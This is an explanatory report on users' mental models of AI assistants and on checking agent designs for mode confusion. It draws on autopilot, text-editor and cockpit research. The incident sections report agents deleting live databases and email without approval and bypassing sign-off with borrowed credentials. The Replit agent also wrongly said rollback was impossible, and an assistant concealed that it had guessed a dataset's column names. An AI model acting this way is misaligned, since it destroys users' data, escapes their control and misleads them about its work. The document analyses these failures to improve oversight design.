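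A wrong belief should not last long if the product contradicts it, and the WildChat logs allow a rough test of this. O'Brien and colleagues treated each scrambled internet address as one user, which is imperfect because people share addresses and change them. Of the 144 addresses with a request to open a web page, 26 (18%) had such requests in more than one conversation, and those 26 accounted for nearly half of all conversations with such a request. The share with requests in more than one conversation was 10% for running code and 9% for calculations. None of the 62 addresses with a request for an image or other non-text output had one in a second conversation.

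One explanation is that a missing picture is obvious, while an invented summary of a web page looks like a real one. Another is that people who saw their request fail may have given up on the chatbot, leaving only satisfied users in the log. O'Brien and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. If the second is right, users leave after a visible failure instead of learning from it.

Some replies led users to look for the problem in the wrong place. One person linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The assistant could not open the link, so it guessed the column names. When the program failed, the assistant told the user to check that the dataset had those columns, but did not mention that it had guessed their names.

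A correct answer can also leave a user's mistaken belief in place. Someone who gives an assistant a few lines of beginner's Python and asks for the output will probably get the right result, because the model's training data included many similar examples. The user may conclude that the assistant ran the code, and will see no evidence against this until a program is long or unusual enough for the model to guess wrong. An easy test therefore gives almost no information about whether the assistant runs code.

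### Generalising from one answer to the next

People also form beliefs by extending what they have seen an assistant do to tasks they have not tried. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not lead anyone to revise their estimate, so the researchers used early responses to pick pairs that were more likely to do so. They collected 18,972 examples.

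The researchers trained a small language model to predict, from the text of the two questions, whether a person would change their estimate. Given one pair that had changed someone's estimate and one that had not, the model rated the first as more likely to do so 81% of the time. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). A failure on an easy question tended to lower people's expectations for a hard one, while a success on the easy question made little difference.

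It is sensible to predict how a person will do on one question from their answer to another, but this can fail with a language model. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then got a basic arithmetic question wrong. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the arithmetic right.

Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how a more capable model can serve people worse if they overestimate what it can do. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally the easier of the two. A user who knows the first model's limits asks it only about arithmetic and never gets a wrong answer. A user who believes the second model is good at all mathematics, and asks it ten questions on each of the three subjects, gets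 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Whether this user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The researchers built that cost into their score. Let *b* be a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer correctly, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Each case scores

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where α is the weight on the model's wrong answers. The researchers average this over many cases and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A given α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. For the person who needs 50% confidence, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. For the person who needs 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392.

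The reversal is striking but small, and it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. When α is that large, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model goes on to get wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that, on average, people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it was about to fail. This holds for all eight models. Arguably, the more important result is that people who had seen one answer could not tell where any of the models would go wrong.

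These models are long out of date, and the participants were judging an unnamed model from a single answer rather than using one for their own work. The same habit could still affect beliefs about operating conditions. A user who gets a correct answer after a web search may expect the next answer to be equally reliable, even if the assistant produces it from training data. Vafa and colleagues varied the question but not the operating condition, so this is a guess, but their method could be used to test it.

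### Whether understanding improves oversight

If wrong beliefs cause misplaced reliance, explaining the system better might reduce it. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people catch errors. The study recruited 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including that a language model continued the user's text and that software filtered the results. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Pressing Tab brought up as many as five suggestions, and the researchers had inserted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

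Of those who saw the longer video, 79% knew that software filtered the suggestions, compared with 21% of the others. But they were no better at checking the suggestions. Flawed ones made up 23% of those they accepted, compared with 15% in the other group. In a 300-word letter, this came to about 3.3 flawed suggestions rather than 1.8, and the finished letters also contained more errors. Both groups still did better than chance, since someone choosing at random would have picked a flawed suggestion about 40% of the time.

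The experiment provides no evidence that the explanation improved oversight, and only weak evidence that it made oversight worse. In the researchers' eight-person pilot, the difference went the other way, with flawed suggestions making up 11% of those accepted after the longer video and 22% after the shorter one. In the main experiment, only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. When the researchers included native language in the analysis, the difference in flawed suggestions accepted per word was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073).

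Rismani and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it. Those who saw the longer video did rate the assistant as easier to use, though this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The video's content may also matter, because it explained how the assistant produced suggestions but apparently not how often they were wrong. Hearing that software filters the suggestions might even be reassuring. All the participants noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, so the problem was not that they were unaware of the errors.

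Accurate beliefs do help with other things. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that people with valid ideas about an information-seeking dialogue system had more successful conversations with it. But getting a system to do a task is a different skill from noticing when it has done the task badly, so designers who want users to check results better need to measure how well they check them.

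### Comparing the methods

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that some researchers evaluate how people understand a specific system, while others explore popular theories about a whole class of systems. A product team mostly needs the first kind, because whether an assistant searched the web depends on the particular product and message. The review also found that researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the customs of their field than on theory. Sanchez and colleagues add that the methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare.

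| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from an assistant with known abilities | Which missing abilities people ask for, and what reply they get | Beliefs that do not affect the wording of a request; whether the user was experimenting |
| Interviews, thinking aloud, drawing | People's reasons, and beliefs the researcher had not thought of | How common a belief is; whether people act on it when busy |
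| Prediction tasks | Whether a belief leads to the right expectation, across many people | What people do in their own work |
| Questions during a task | What a user believes just as they rely on an answer | What the user would have noticed without the question |

Logs are not much help to a designer who wants to know whether users realise that the assistant may have received only part of a long contract, because people ask about a termination clause in the same words whatever they believe. O'Brien and colleagues had this trouble in an early attempt at their study, when they could not agree on whether users who asked if code "works" were assuming that the assistant could run it. Their agreement was only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.72 after they restricted themselves to eight clearer kinds of request and tightened the definitions.

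Interviews would show how people imagine the assistant reading a file, but may not show whether they apply that knowledge when using it. Sarter and Woods found this kind of inert knowledge among pilots. A user may correctly explain that a long file does not always fit in the assistant's context, and an hour later accept "there is no such clause" without question.

A prediction task gives a better idea of what the user would do. The designer could show people the assistant's "no" for a 10-page contract and for a 900-page one, and ask how likely it is in each case that the clause is really absent. People who give the same estimate for both are ignoring the condition, even if they can state it. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) distinguishes prediction questions from factual questions and requests for an explanation in the user's own words, and notes that there are no shared guidelines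 for writing any of them. Poor wording can easily make the answers misleading. In the writing experiment, 21% of those who saw the longer video failed to reject the statement that the assistant "does not rely on AI", although the interviews showed that everyone knew it did. Rismani and colleagues suspect that these participants overlooked the "not".

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes the long-standing research practice of questioning people in the middle of another task. The assistant could ask, just after its answer, how much of the contract the user thinks it read, and the designer could compare the reply with the software's record. If 200 users each answer once and 30% are wrong, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. However, the question draws attention to the condition, which may remove the problem the designer wants to measure. It is safer to ask each user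 only once, after they have accepted or rejected the answer, and to leave some users unasked for comparison. If the designer knows which answers were right, the designer can also use the data to check whether users with the correct belief were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

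## Checking an agent's design for states the user will misread

Once a team knows roughly what users believe, it can test a design against those beliefs before anyone uses the product. The designer draws one diagram of the states the machine can be in and another of the states the user thinks it can be in, then searches for sequences of events after which the two no longer match. Researchers developed the method for autopilots, but it also works fairly well for agents because their permission settings are modes in the ordinary sense.

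### Comparing two diagrams

A *state diagram* shows a system's states, the *transitions* between them, and the event that triggers each transition. A desk lamp has two states and one event, a press of the switch. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann compared a diagram of the machine with a diagram of what the user knows about it from the manual and the display. Their method also requires specifying which differences between states matter for the task. The user's diagram can be much smaller than the machine's without causing trouble, because the user can ignore the other differences. For example, a pilot can ignore most of what an autopilot computes but has to know whether the aircraft will stop climbing at its assigned altitude.

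Degani and Heymann named three kinds of mismatch. In an *error state*, the user believes the machine is in one state when it is in another, and the difference matters for the task. In a *restricting state*, the machine responds to some action in a way that is missing from the user's diagram. For example, someone who does not know that the Escape key halts an agent may halt it by accident while trying to close a menu. In an *augmenting state*, the user's diagram contains an option that the machine lacks or that is disabled, such as a web search that an administrator has switched off.

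A designer can compare two small diagrams on paper. Rushby (2002) automated this comparison in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. *Model checking* is an exhaustive search through every state a described system can reach. Rushby's program, Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), tries the possible events in different orders until it finds a state that breaks a stated condition or runs out of new states. If it finds a state that breaks the condition, it prints the events that led there.

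### What the search found in an autopilot

Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew received clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed a limit that would make the autopilot stop the climb there. Passing 4,000 feet, he made a harmless change to the way the autopilot controlled the climb. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to its target that the autopilot switched itself into a levelling-off mode, which also disarmed the limit. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to set a faster climb. This took the autopilot out of levelling-off mode, and with no limit armed, the aircraft kept climbing. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The limit had in fact armed and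 then disarmed itself, and the only sign of this was that a small window had gone from "ALT" to blank.

Rushby described the machine with two variables, the autopilot's current mode and whether the limit was armed. The pilot's diagram had only one, whether the climb had a limit. In this diagram, an armed limit stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off. The two diagrams agree as long as the following holds:

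pilot believes there is a limit = (limit is armed) or (mode is levelling off)

Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds, the same one that had surprised the captain. It occurs when the pilot arms the limit, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot then selects a rate of climb.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the same case by hand and proposed keeping the limit armed until the aircraft reached its altitude to fix the fault. When Rushby added their change to the description, Murφ found that a pilot who told the autopilot to hold its present altitude would now disarm the limit without knowing it. Rushby corrected that, and Murφ found a third problem: pressing the arming button a second time during levelling-off would make the pilot think the limit was off while the aircraft was still levelling. After one more change, Murφ checked all seven reachable states and found no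 disagreement.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, by adding an event that could make the pilot's belief wrong at any moment. Murφ then found numerous errors. Rushby added a light that was on exactly when the limit was armed, and a rule that the pilot looks at it before doing anything. With both, the pilot's belief was right after every action. It could still be wrong between actions, but Rushby considered this unimportant because it led to no surprise when the pilot acted.

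These diagrams were deliberately simple, and Rushby did not know whether they matched the real autopilot. Others have since applied the approach to larger systems. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, checked a specification for a system that drivers use. They found 23 nondeterministic transitions, in which the same event could have more than one result, and 52 that failed at least one test of whether the interface conveyed the system's state to the driver.

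### A coding agent with six states

Many coding agents offer something like three permission settings: *plan only*, in which the agent reads files and proposes changes but makes none; *ask before each change*; and *act without asking*. Suppose a developer starts a session by typing "Don't touch the customer table", then asks the agent to tidy up an old application and its database. After some hours the session is too long for the context window, so the software replaces it with a summary, a step developers call *compaction*. The summary may leave out the instruction about the customer table.

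For the moment, assume that the software enforces the permission setting, the screen always shows it, and the model follows any instruction it still has. The machine then has six states, since the instruction can be either held or lost under each of the three settings. There are 18 transitions between these states. From each state, the developer can switch to either of the other two settings, which accounts for 12. Under each setting, a summary can drop the instruction, which adds three, and the developer can restore it by typing it again, which adds the last three.

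The developer's diagram has three states, one for each setting, and six transitions. The developer didn't include the instruction as something that can change, because they gave it once and it is still visible if they scroll up. The diagram is therefore missing the three transitions in which a summary drops the instruction, and nothing on the screen shows when they happen.

The search is short enough to do by hand. At the start, the agent asks before each change and still has the instruction. One event can either move it to one of the other two settings with the instruction intact, or make it lose the instruction while the setting stays the same. A second event can reach the two remaining states. All six states are at most two events from the start, and the developer's prediction about the customer table is wrong in three of them.

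| State of the machine | What the developer expects | What can happen | Cue that removes the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only, instruction held | The plan avoids the customer table | As expected | None needed |
| Plan only, instruction lost | The plan avoids the customer table | The plan includes changes to it | A list, at the top of the plan, of the instructions the agent had when writing it |
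| Ask first, instruction held | No request will involve the table | As expected | None needed |
| Ask first, instruction lost | No request will involve the table | The agent requests approval for a change to it | A request that names the table and shows the agent's current instructions |
| Act without asking, instruction held | The agent leaves the table alone | As expected | None needed |
| Act without asking, instruction lost | The agent leaves the table alone | The agent changes it immediately | An alert when the summary drops the instruction, with a pause until the developer replies |

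The mismatches differ in how much harm they do. In the first case, a plan that includes the customer table is dangerous only if the developer approves it without reading it; otherwise it is a nuisance. In the second, the request "Run cleanup.sh?" doesn't show that the script empties the table, and a developer who thinks the table is off limits has little reason to open the script. In the third, the developer learns about the change after it has happened.

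The same state can also arise in two ways. The developer makes a mode error if they switch to "act without asking" because the last few changes were fine, when the summary has already dropped the instruction. If they chose that setting at the start and went to lunch before the summary dropped the instruction, none of their actions was wrong for the state at the time, so the result is a pure automation surprise.

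All three cues work only if the software takes the list of instructions from the text that the model receives after the summary, as Rushby's light reflected the actual state of the limit. A list copied from the original chat would show the instruction as present in all six states, which is worse than no list. A notice that says only "this conversation has been summarised" is also weak, because it appears whether or not the instruction survived, so the developer would have to retype every instruction after every notice.

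The pause needs its own check because it adds a state in which the agent is waiting while the absent developer believes it is working. The alert must therefore reach the developer's phone as well as the screen. Rushby's test for the forgetful pilot would have missed the worst of the original mismatches because it compared the two diagrams only after the pilot acted. An agent that acts without asking does its damage between user actions, so the designer must also compare the diagrams before each agent action.

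Developers can sometimes remove the extra states instead of displaying them. If the agent's database account has no permission to write to the customer table, the agent cannot change that table whether or not the summary kept the instruction. For changes to that table, the machine then has three states, and the developer's simple diagram is correct. This works for rules that software can recognise, but not for an instruction such as "check with me before you do anything I might regret".

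### An instruction lost in summarising

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The request ended with "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue, quoted by Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary omitted the instruction. The agent began deleting email. Yue sent four messages from a phone in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", then ran to the computer to stop it there.

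If that account is right, the deletion began as an automation surprise of the kind in the last row of the table. Yue could not have known from the earlier trials that the agent could enter a state without the instruction, because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. The agent no longer had the instruction at that point, so it was not disobeying. Yue was less sure of the full explanation. Yue had earlier tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction and may have missed one, according to a follow-up post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

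The stop messages are a separate failure. If they waited in a queue while the agent finished a series of commands, Yue's diagram included a way to stop the agent that the chat window did not provide, which is an augmenting state. If the model received them and carried on, it disobeyed. Yue's posts do not establish which happened. The damage is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, while *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200 were irreversibly deleted.

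The incident prompted an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of them.

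The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction right after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The percentages are rough because the sessions came from only 20 random seeds, with five follow-up messages each. Still, the results suggest that many deletions would remain if a notice told users to repeat their instructions.

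In a larger set of tests, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Retention depended heavily on the length of the text. In one set of sessions, it was around 90% when the software summarised 10,000 tokens and fell as the text grew towards 100,000, which fits Yue's experience with the two inboxes. The team raised retention above 90% by extracting the user's standing instructions, keeping them separately from the summary and adding them back afterwards. The display in the coding example could show the same list, so that the developer and the model work from one text.

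Stronger models lose instructions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks. One benchmark has three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet, and states them only in the first message. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

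Because of that pattern, a developer who judges the agent by its progress would not notice the loss. The agent can reread its own files to find out how far it has got, but it loses a rule that exists only in the conversation if the summary omits it. Summarising earlier or later made little difference to the scores of the two models with million-token windows.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent afterwards wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and violated explicit instructions not to proceed without approval.

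The agent's behaviour looks like disobedience. The instruction was apparently still available, since the agent referred to it when it admitted what it had done, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. For the user, the freeze was an augmenting state. "Freeze" sounds like a setting, and programmers know code freezes that software enforces, but this one seems to have been only an instruction. This was not a mode error in the strict sense, because the machine had no freeze mode that Lemkin could misread. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of test and live databases and work on a planning-only mode. He was promising an enforced state like the one Lemkin had tried to create with an instruction.

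A second mismatch followed when the agent told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. He believed it until he recovered the data himself. The technology news site The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback covering "any database changes". Rollback was available in the machine but missing from the user's diagram, so this was a restricting state, and the agent's own answer had caused it. A permanent "restore" button showing the time of the last saved version would have corrected the belief without relying on the model. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had better understood how such tools behave.

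### The 2026 taxonomy of agent failures

Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified 695 incidents, taken from two public databases as of June 2026, in which a person used or encountered an AI agent. They count chatbots and voice assistants as agents. They read the incidents and developed 12 kinds of failure, which they call "failure modes". One incident can belong to several.

They also divided the incidents by the system's level of autonomy. In the low-autonomy group, the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the high-autonomy group, which has 242 incidents, the system led and the user only delegated, approved or watched.

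| When it arises | Kind of failure | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear that it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear where information comes from | 224 | 40 |
| | User cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | User cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| | Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
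| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| | Error is visible but too late to stop | 60 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| | Nobody can undo or repair the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| | Permission spreads beyond its original purpose | 44 | 28 |
| | User becomes unhealthily dependent | 54 | 5 |

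The paper mainly argues that a failure depends on the agent's setup as well as on the model. The setup determines how much the agent does between points where a person is involved, whether one of those points comes before the consequential step, and whether anyone can reverse the result. A designer can put all three in a state diagram. According to the paper, approval steps can fail because the agent skips one, because the one operation that matters doesn't have one, or because the user approves everything out of habit. The paper describes a prohibition typed into a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others rather than a boundary it cannot cross".

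The counts describe only what journalists and volunteers wrote down, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between them. In a sample of 280 records they had not selected, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that their search missed roughly 230 incidents overall. None of the 23 required a new category.

Their conclusion about autonomy is stronger than the data support. They argue that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than whether one happens, because all 12 kinds occur at both levels. But the databases do not record how many sessions went well, so it is unclear whether failures become rarer. The high-autonomy group also includes both users who approve each proposal and users who approve none, so a designer cannot use the counts to judge whether "ask before each change" is safer than "act without asking".

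The collection contains several cases that help to separate mode errors from other failures.

| Incident | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze | Disobedience; user also took an instruction for an enforced state |
| Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, December 2025 | Agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours | Hidden permission |
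| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Agent deleted email after a summary lost the instruction to wait | Automation surprise; cause of the ignored stop messages unclear |
| Cursor coding agent at the company PocketOS | Agent deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds, using an access token issued for managing domains | Hidden permission, possibly with disobedience |
| Antigravity, Google's coding agent | Agent was clearing one project's cache and deleted a whole drive partition | Wrong command within a known state |

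None of the five cases is clearly a mode error, partly because the agents took the harmful actions themselves. The two cases with hidden permissions come closest. When a token labelled for domains can also delete databases, the agent is in a state its user doesn't know about, and a diagram listing what each credential allows would reveal it. A diagram would not have predicted the Antigravity deletion, because the agent had permission to delete files and was supposed to delete some, but deleted the wrong ones.

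### What the diagrams leave out

The method accounts for what users know and see, but not whether they pay attention. Rushby acknowledged that it cannot help with operators who cannot recall the right mental model or have too much to attend to. In the coding example, the check counts a mismatch as solved once the approval request names the customer table, but a developer who has already approved forty requests that afternoon may approve this one without noticing the name.

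The machine's side is difficult to check because a model does not behave in one fixed way within a state. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four open-weight models written procedures for office tasks such as checking a business customer's identity. With the whole procedure in the prompt, the smallest model used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per procedure, and 44 on one of them. When software instead gave the models one step at a time, they used at least half the expected tools in 95 to 99% of runs, up from 76 to 95%, but three of the four lost between 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points of accuracy. Designers can make an agent follow a diagram more closely this way, usually with some loss of accuracy, but the model's behavior within each step can still vary.

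The six-state example assumed that a model obeys any instruction it still has, but the inbox experiment showed that it does not always do so. A cautious designer can drop the assumption and let the agent in the diagram do anything its permissions allow. Rushby's description of the autopilot was similarly loose and permitted even physically impossible sequences of events. If the loose description contains no surprise of the kind being tested for, the real system won't either, because it can do only some of what the description allows.

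Under this stricter test, the two states of "act without asking" are treated as one, because the agent can change the customer table whether or not it still has the instruction. Only the permission setting and the limits on the database account count as protection, and only if the software applies them to every way the agent can make a change. If it does, the check can establish that an agent in "plan only" cannot change the table. Repeated trials, like those with the inbox, are still needed to estimate how often an agent that is free to change the table will do so.

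## Choosing cues from research on text editors, cockpits and cars

Rushby's warning light worked only because the modelled pilot looked at it before every action, which real people often don't do. Experiments with text editors, flight simulators and car displays show how often people notice different kinds of cue and whether they understand the ones they notice.

### A mode held in place by the foot

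In the text editor vi, the same keys either type letters or move the cursor, depending on the mode. Pressing "i" starts inserting text, and pressing Escape returns to moving the cursor. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) compared four versions of a simplified vi. In two versions, people changed mode with "i" and Escape. In the other two, they held down the sustain pedal of an electric piano while inserting text. One keyboard version and one pedal version also turned the whole screen dark pink during insertion.

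Twelve people who knew vi well and twelve who had never used it tried all four versions. In each text, they had to insert "errorerror" after each of 75 words in capitals. Every few seconds, a second computer beeped until they clicked on a number, so they kept leaving the editor and coming back to it. The researchers counted a mode error when someone typed a movement command during insertion, or typed part of "errorerror" while the keys were set to move the cursor.

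The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. The choice between pedal and keyboard accounted for 11 to 16% of the variation in the number of errors, and the screen colour for 4 to 5%. The pedal also helped people resume editing faster after an interruption, while the colour had no significant effect on how quickly they resumed. Sellen and colleagues caution that such comparisons depend on how strong each cue is. A flashing screen might have worked better than a pink one, but it might also have been more distracting.

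Unlike the keys, the pedal used the foot, left the hands free, and needed constant pressure. To find out which of these differences mattered, the researchers gave 15 experienced vi users a second pedal that worked like caps lock, with one press to start inserting and another to stop. This pedal also used the foot and freed the hands, but it was no better than the keyboard by the stricter of two ways of counting errors. The held pedal was clearly better than both.

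Like the finger on the Shift key in Raskin's example, the foot on the pedal keeps the user aware of the mode for as long as it lasts. The user can also feel the pedal without looking away from the text. The pink screen was also visible throughout the mode, but people could read the words on it without thinking about the colour. The experiments do not fully separate the effort of holding the pedal from the sensation of it. Sellen and colleagues suggest separating them by having the machine press on the user's arm during one of the modes.

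Eleven of the 15 people ranked the held pedal first. However, it suits short, frequent departures from the main task, because a foot would tire during long ones, and it distinguishes only two states. In the second experiment, people pressed or released it a fraction of a second too early or late 18 times, compared with twice for the pedal that latched.

Experts in vi made more mode errors than novices on average, although the difference was not quite significant. Sellen and colleagues suggest that errors matter less to experts because they correct them quickly. Novices often checked the screen deliberately after an interruption. The colour helped them even when they had the pedal, but it made no difference for experts using the pedal.

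Experts using the keyboard habitually pressed Escape when they were unsure of the mode, which is safe in vi because Escape leads to the same mode wherever the user starts. An extra press on the latching pedal would have switched the mode, so people who were unsure had no safe action. Designers can provide one by using a command that always leads to the same harmless state instead of a single button that switches back and forth.

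Sound can also reduce mode errors. Sellen and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Andrew Monk in which a sound that accompanied each keystroke and varied with the mode cut these errors by a third. Because the sound came with the keystroke, it could not prevent the first wrong one. That is good enough in a text editor, where a stray letter is easy to delete, but not for an action the user can't undo. With a continuous tone, the user would know the mode before acting, but few people would want to hear one all day.

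### Twenty pilots on a one-hour flight

The people in the vi experiments knew what both modes did and only had to remember which one they were in, but airline pilots may not know what a mode does. To study this, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown airliners with computerised cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor played the co-pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers built events into the flight and asked most of their questions during quiet moments, so that pilots had to apply what they knew in context.

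Just before takeoff, the pilots explained how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle sets engine power by moving the thrust levers. Below 64 knots, if a pilot only pulls the levers back, the autothrottle pushes them forward again, so the pilot also has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised their mistake, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, "just in case". One of the four who answered correctly thought of the step as standard procedure and did not know what it was for. No one flew the aborted takeoff, so the study tested only what pilots could describe, and some might have done better or worse when flying it.

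Other questions produced similar results.

| Question | Pilots with a complete answer | What the others knew |
|---|---|---|
| How do you abort a takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 of 20 | Pull the levers back and brake, but not disconnect the autothrottle |
| Which two main mode labels will appear during takeoff? | 5 of 20 | Twelve named one label and three named neither |
| When does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 of 20 | Eight knew that it depended on altitude, but not which altitude |
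| How can you leave the automatic approach mode? | 3 of 20 knew all three ways | Seven knew no way at all |

The last question could matter in an emergency, because a pilot whom a controller orders to turn immediately to avoid another aircraft has no time to try a button that does nothing. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off.

These pilots were competent at ordinary flying. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Routine flights seldom reveal gaps in a pilot's knowledge, because pilots can rely on a few methods they know well. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

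During the final descent, the researchers cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice, though the researchers did not measure the delay precisely. They concluded that removing something from a display may be a poor way to signal a problem.

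The pilots also sometimes entered a new target, such as an altitude, and forgot to press the button that made the autopilot use it. Five of the six pilots in training made this mistake, nine times in all, while two of the 14 experienced pilots made it once each. In most cases, the mode's button was on a different panel from the keypad for entering the target. Sarter and Woods think this separation may explain the omissions. If so, putting the two controls together would be a simple fix.

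### Whether pilots look at the mode display

Modern airliners show the current modes as short labels on the main flight display. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reviews two studies that used eye-tracking to test whether pilots look at these labels when they change. In one, Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens had 20 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. In the other, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker had six crews fly a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, with the two pilots swapping roles.

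On the 747, a green box surrounds a new label for the first ten seconds. Even so, pilots did not look at the label within 20 seconds for 34% of the changes they had made themselves, 31% of the automatic changes they could expect from what the aircraft was doing, and 40% of the less expected ones. In the 737 study, pilots did not look at 40% of the 418 changes with eye-tracking data.

Pilots probably skipped the label after their own changes because they thought they knew what they had selected. That is usually reasonable, but it means they would not find out if they had pressed the wrong button, or if the right button had an unexpected effect. The crew at Strasbourg may have made this sort of mistake.

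To prevent such misses, the airline in the 737 study required pilots who noticed a mode change to check the label and then say the new mode aloud, so that both pilots knew about it. Over the 12 flights, the modes changed 521 times and the pilots called out 146 changes. They had looked at the label first in only 32 of those cases. In the remaining 114, the other pilot heard only what the speaker expected the mode to be. A product that requires users to confirm a setting could have the same problem, because people can click "confirm" based on what they expect the setting to be.

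Pilots who did look at the label often did nothing about it. At one point in the 747 flight, the autopilot was in a mode that would keep the aircraft at its cruising altitude instead of starting the planned descent. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label showing the wrong mode but had not changed the mode. The remaining seven either had not looked or had missing eye-tracking data. Three times during each pilot's flight, the researchers also displayed a mode that was wrong for that phase and left it there for several minutes. Pilots looked at the label in 31 of these cases but only once pointed out that it was wrong.

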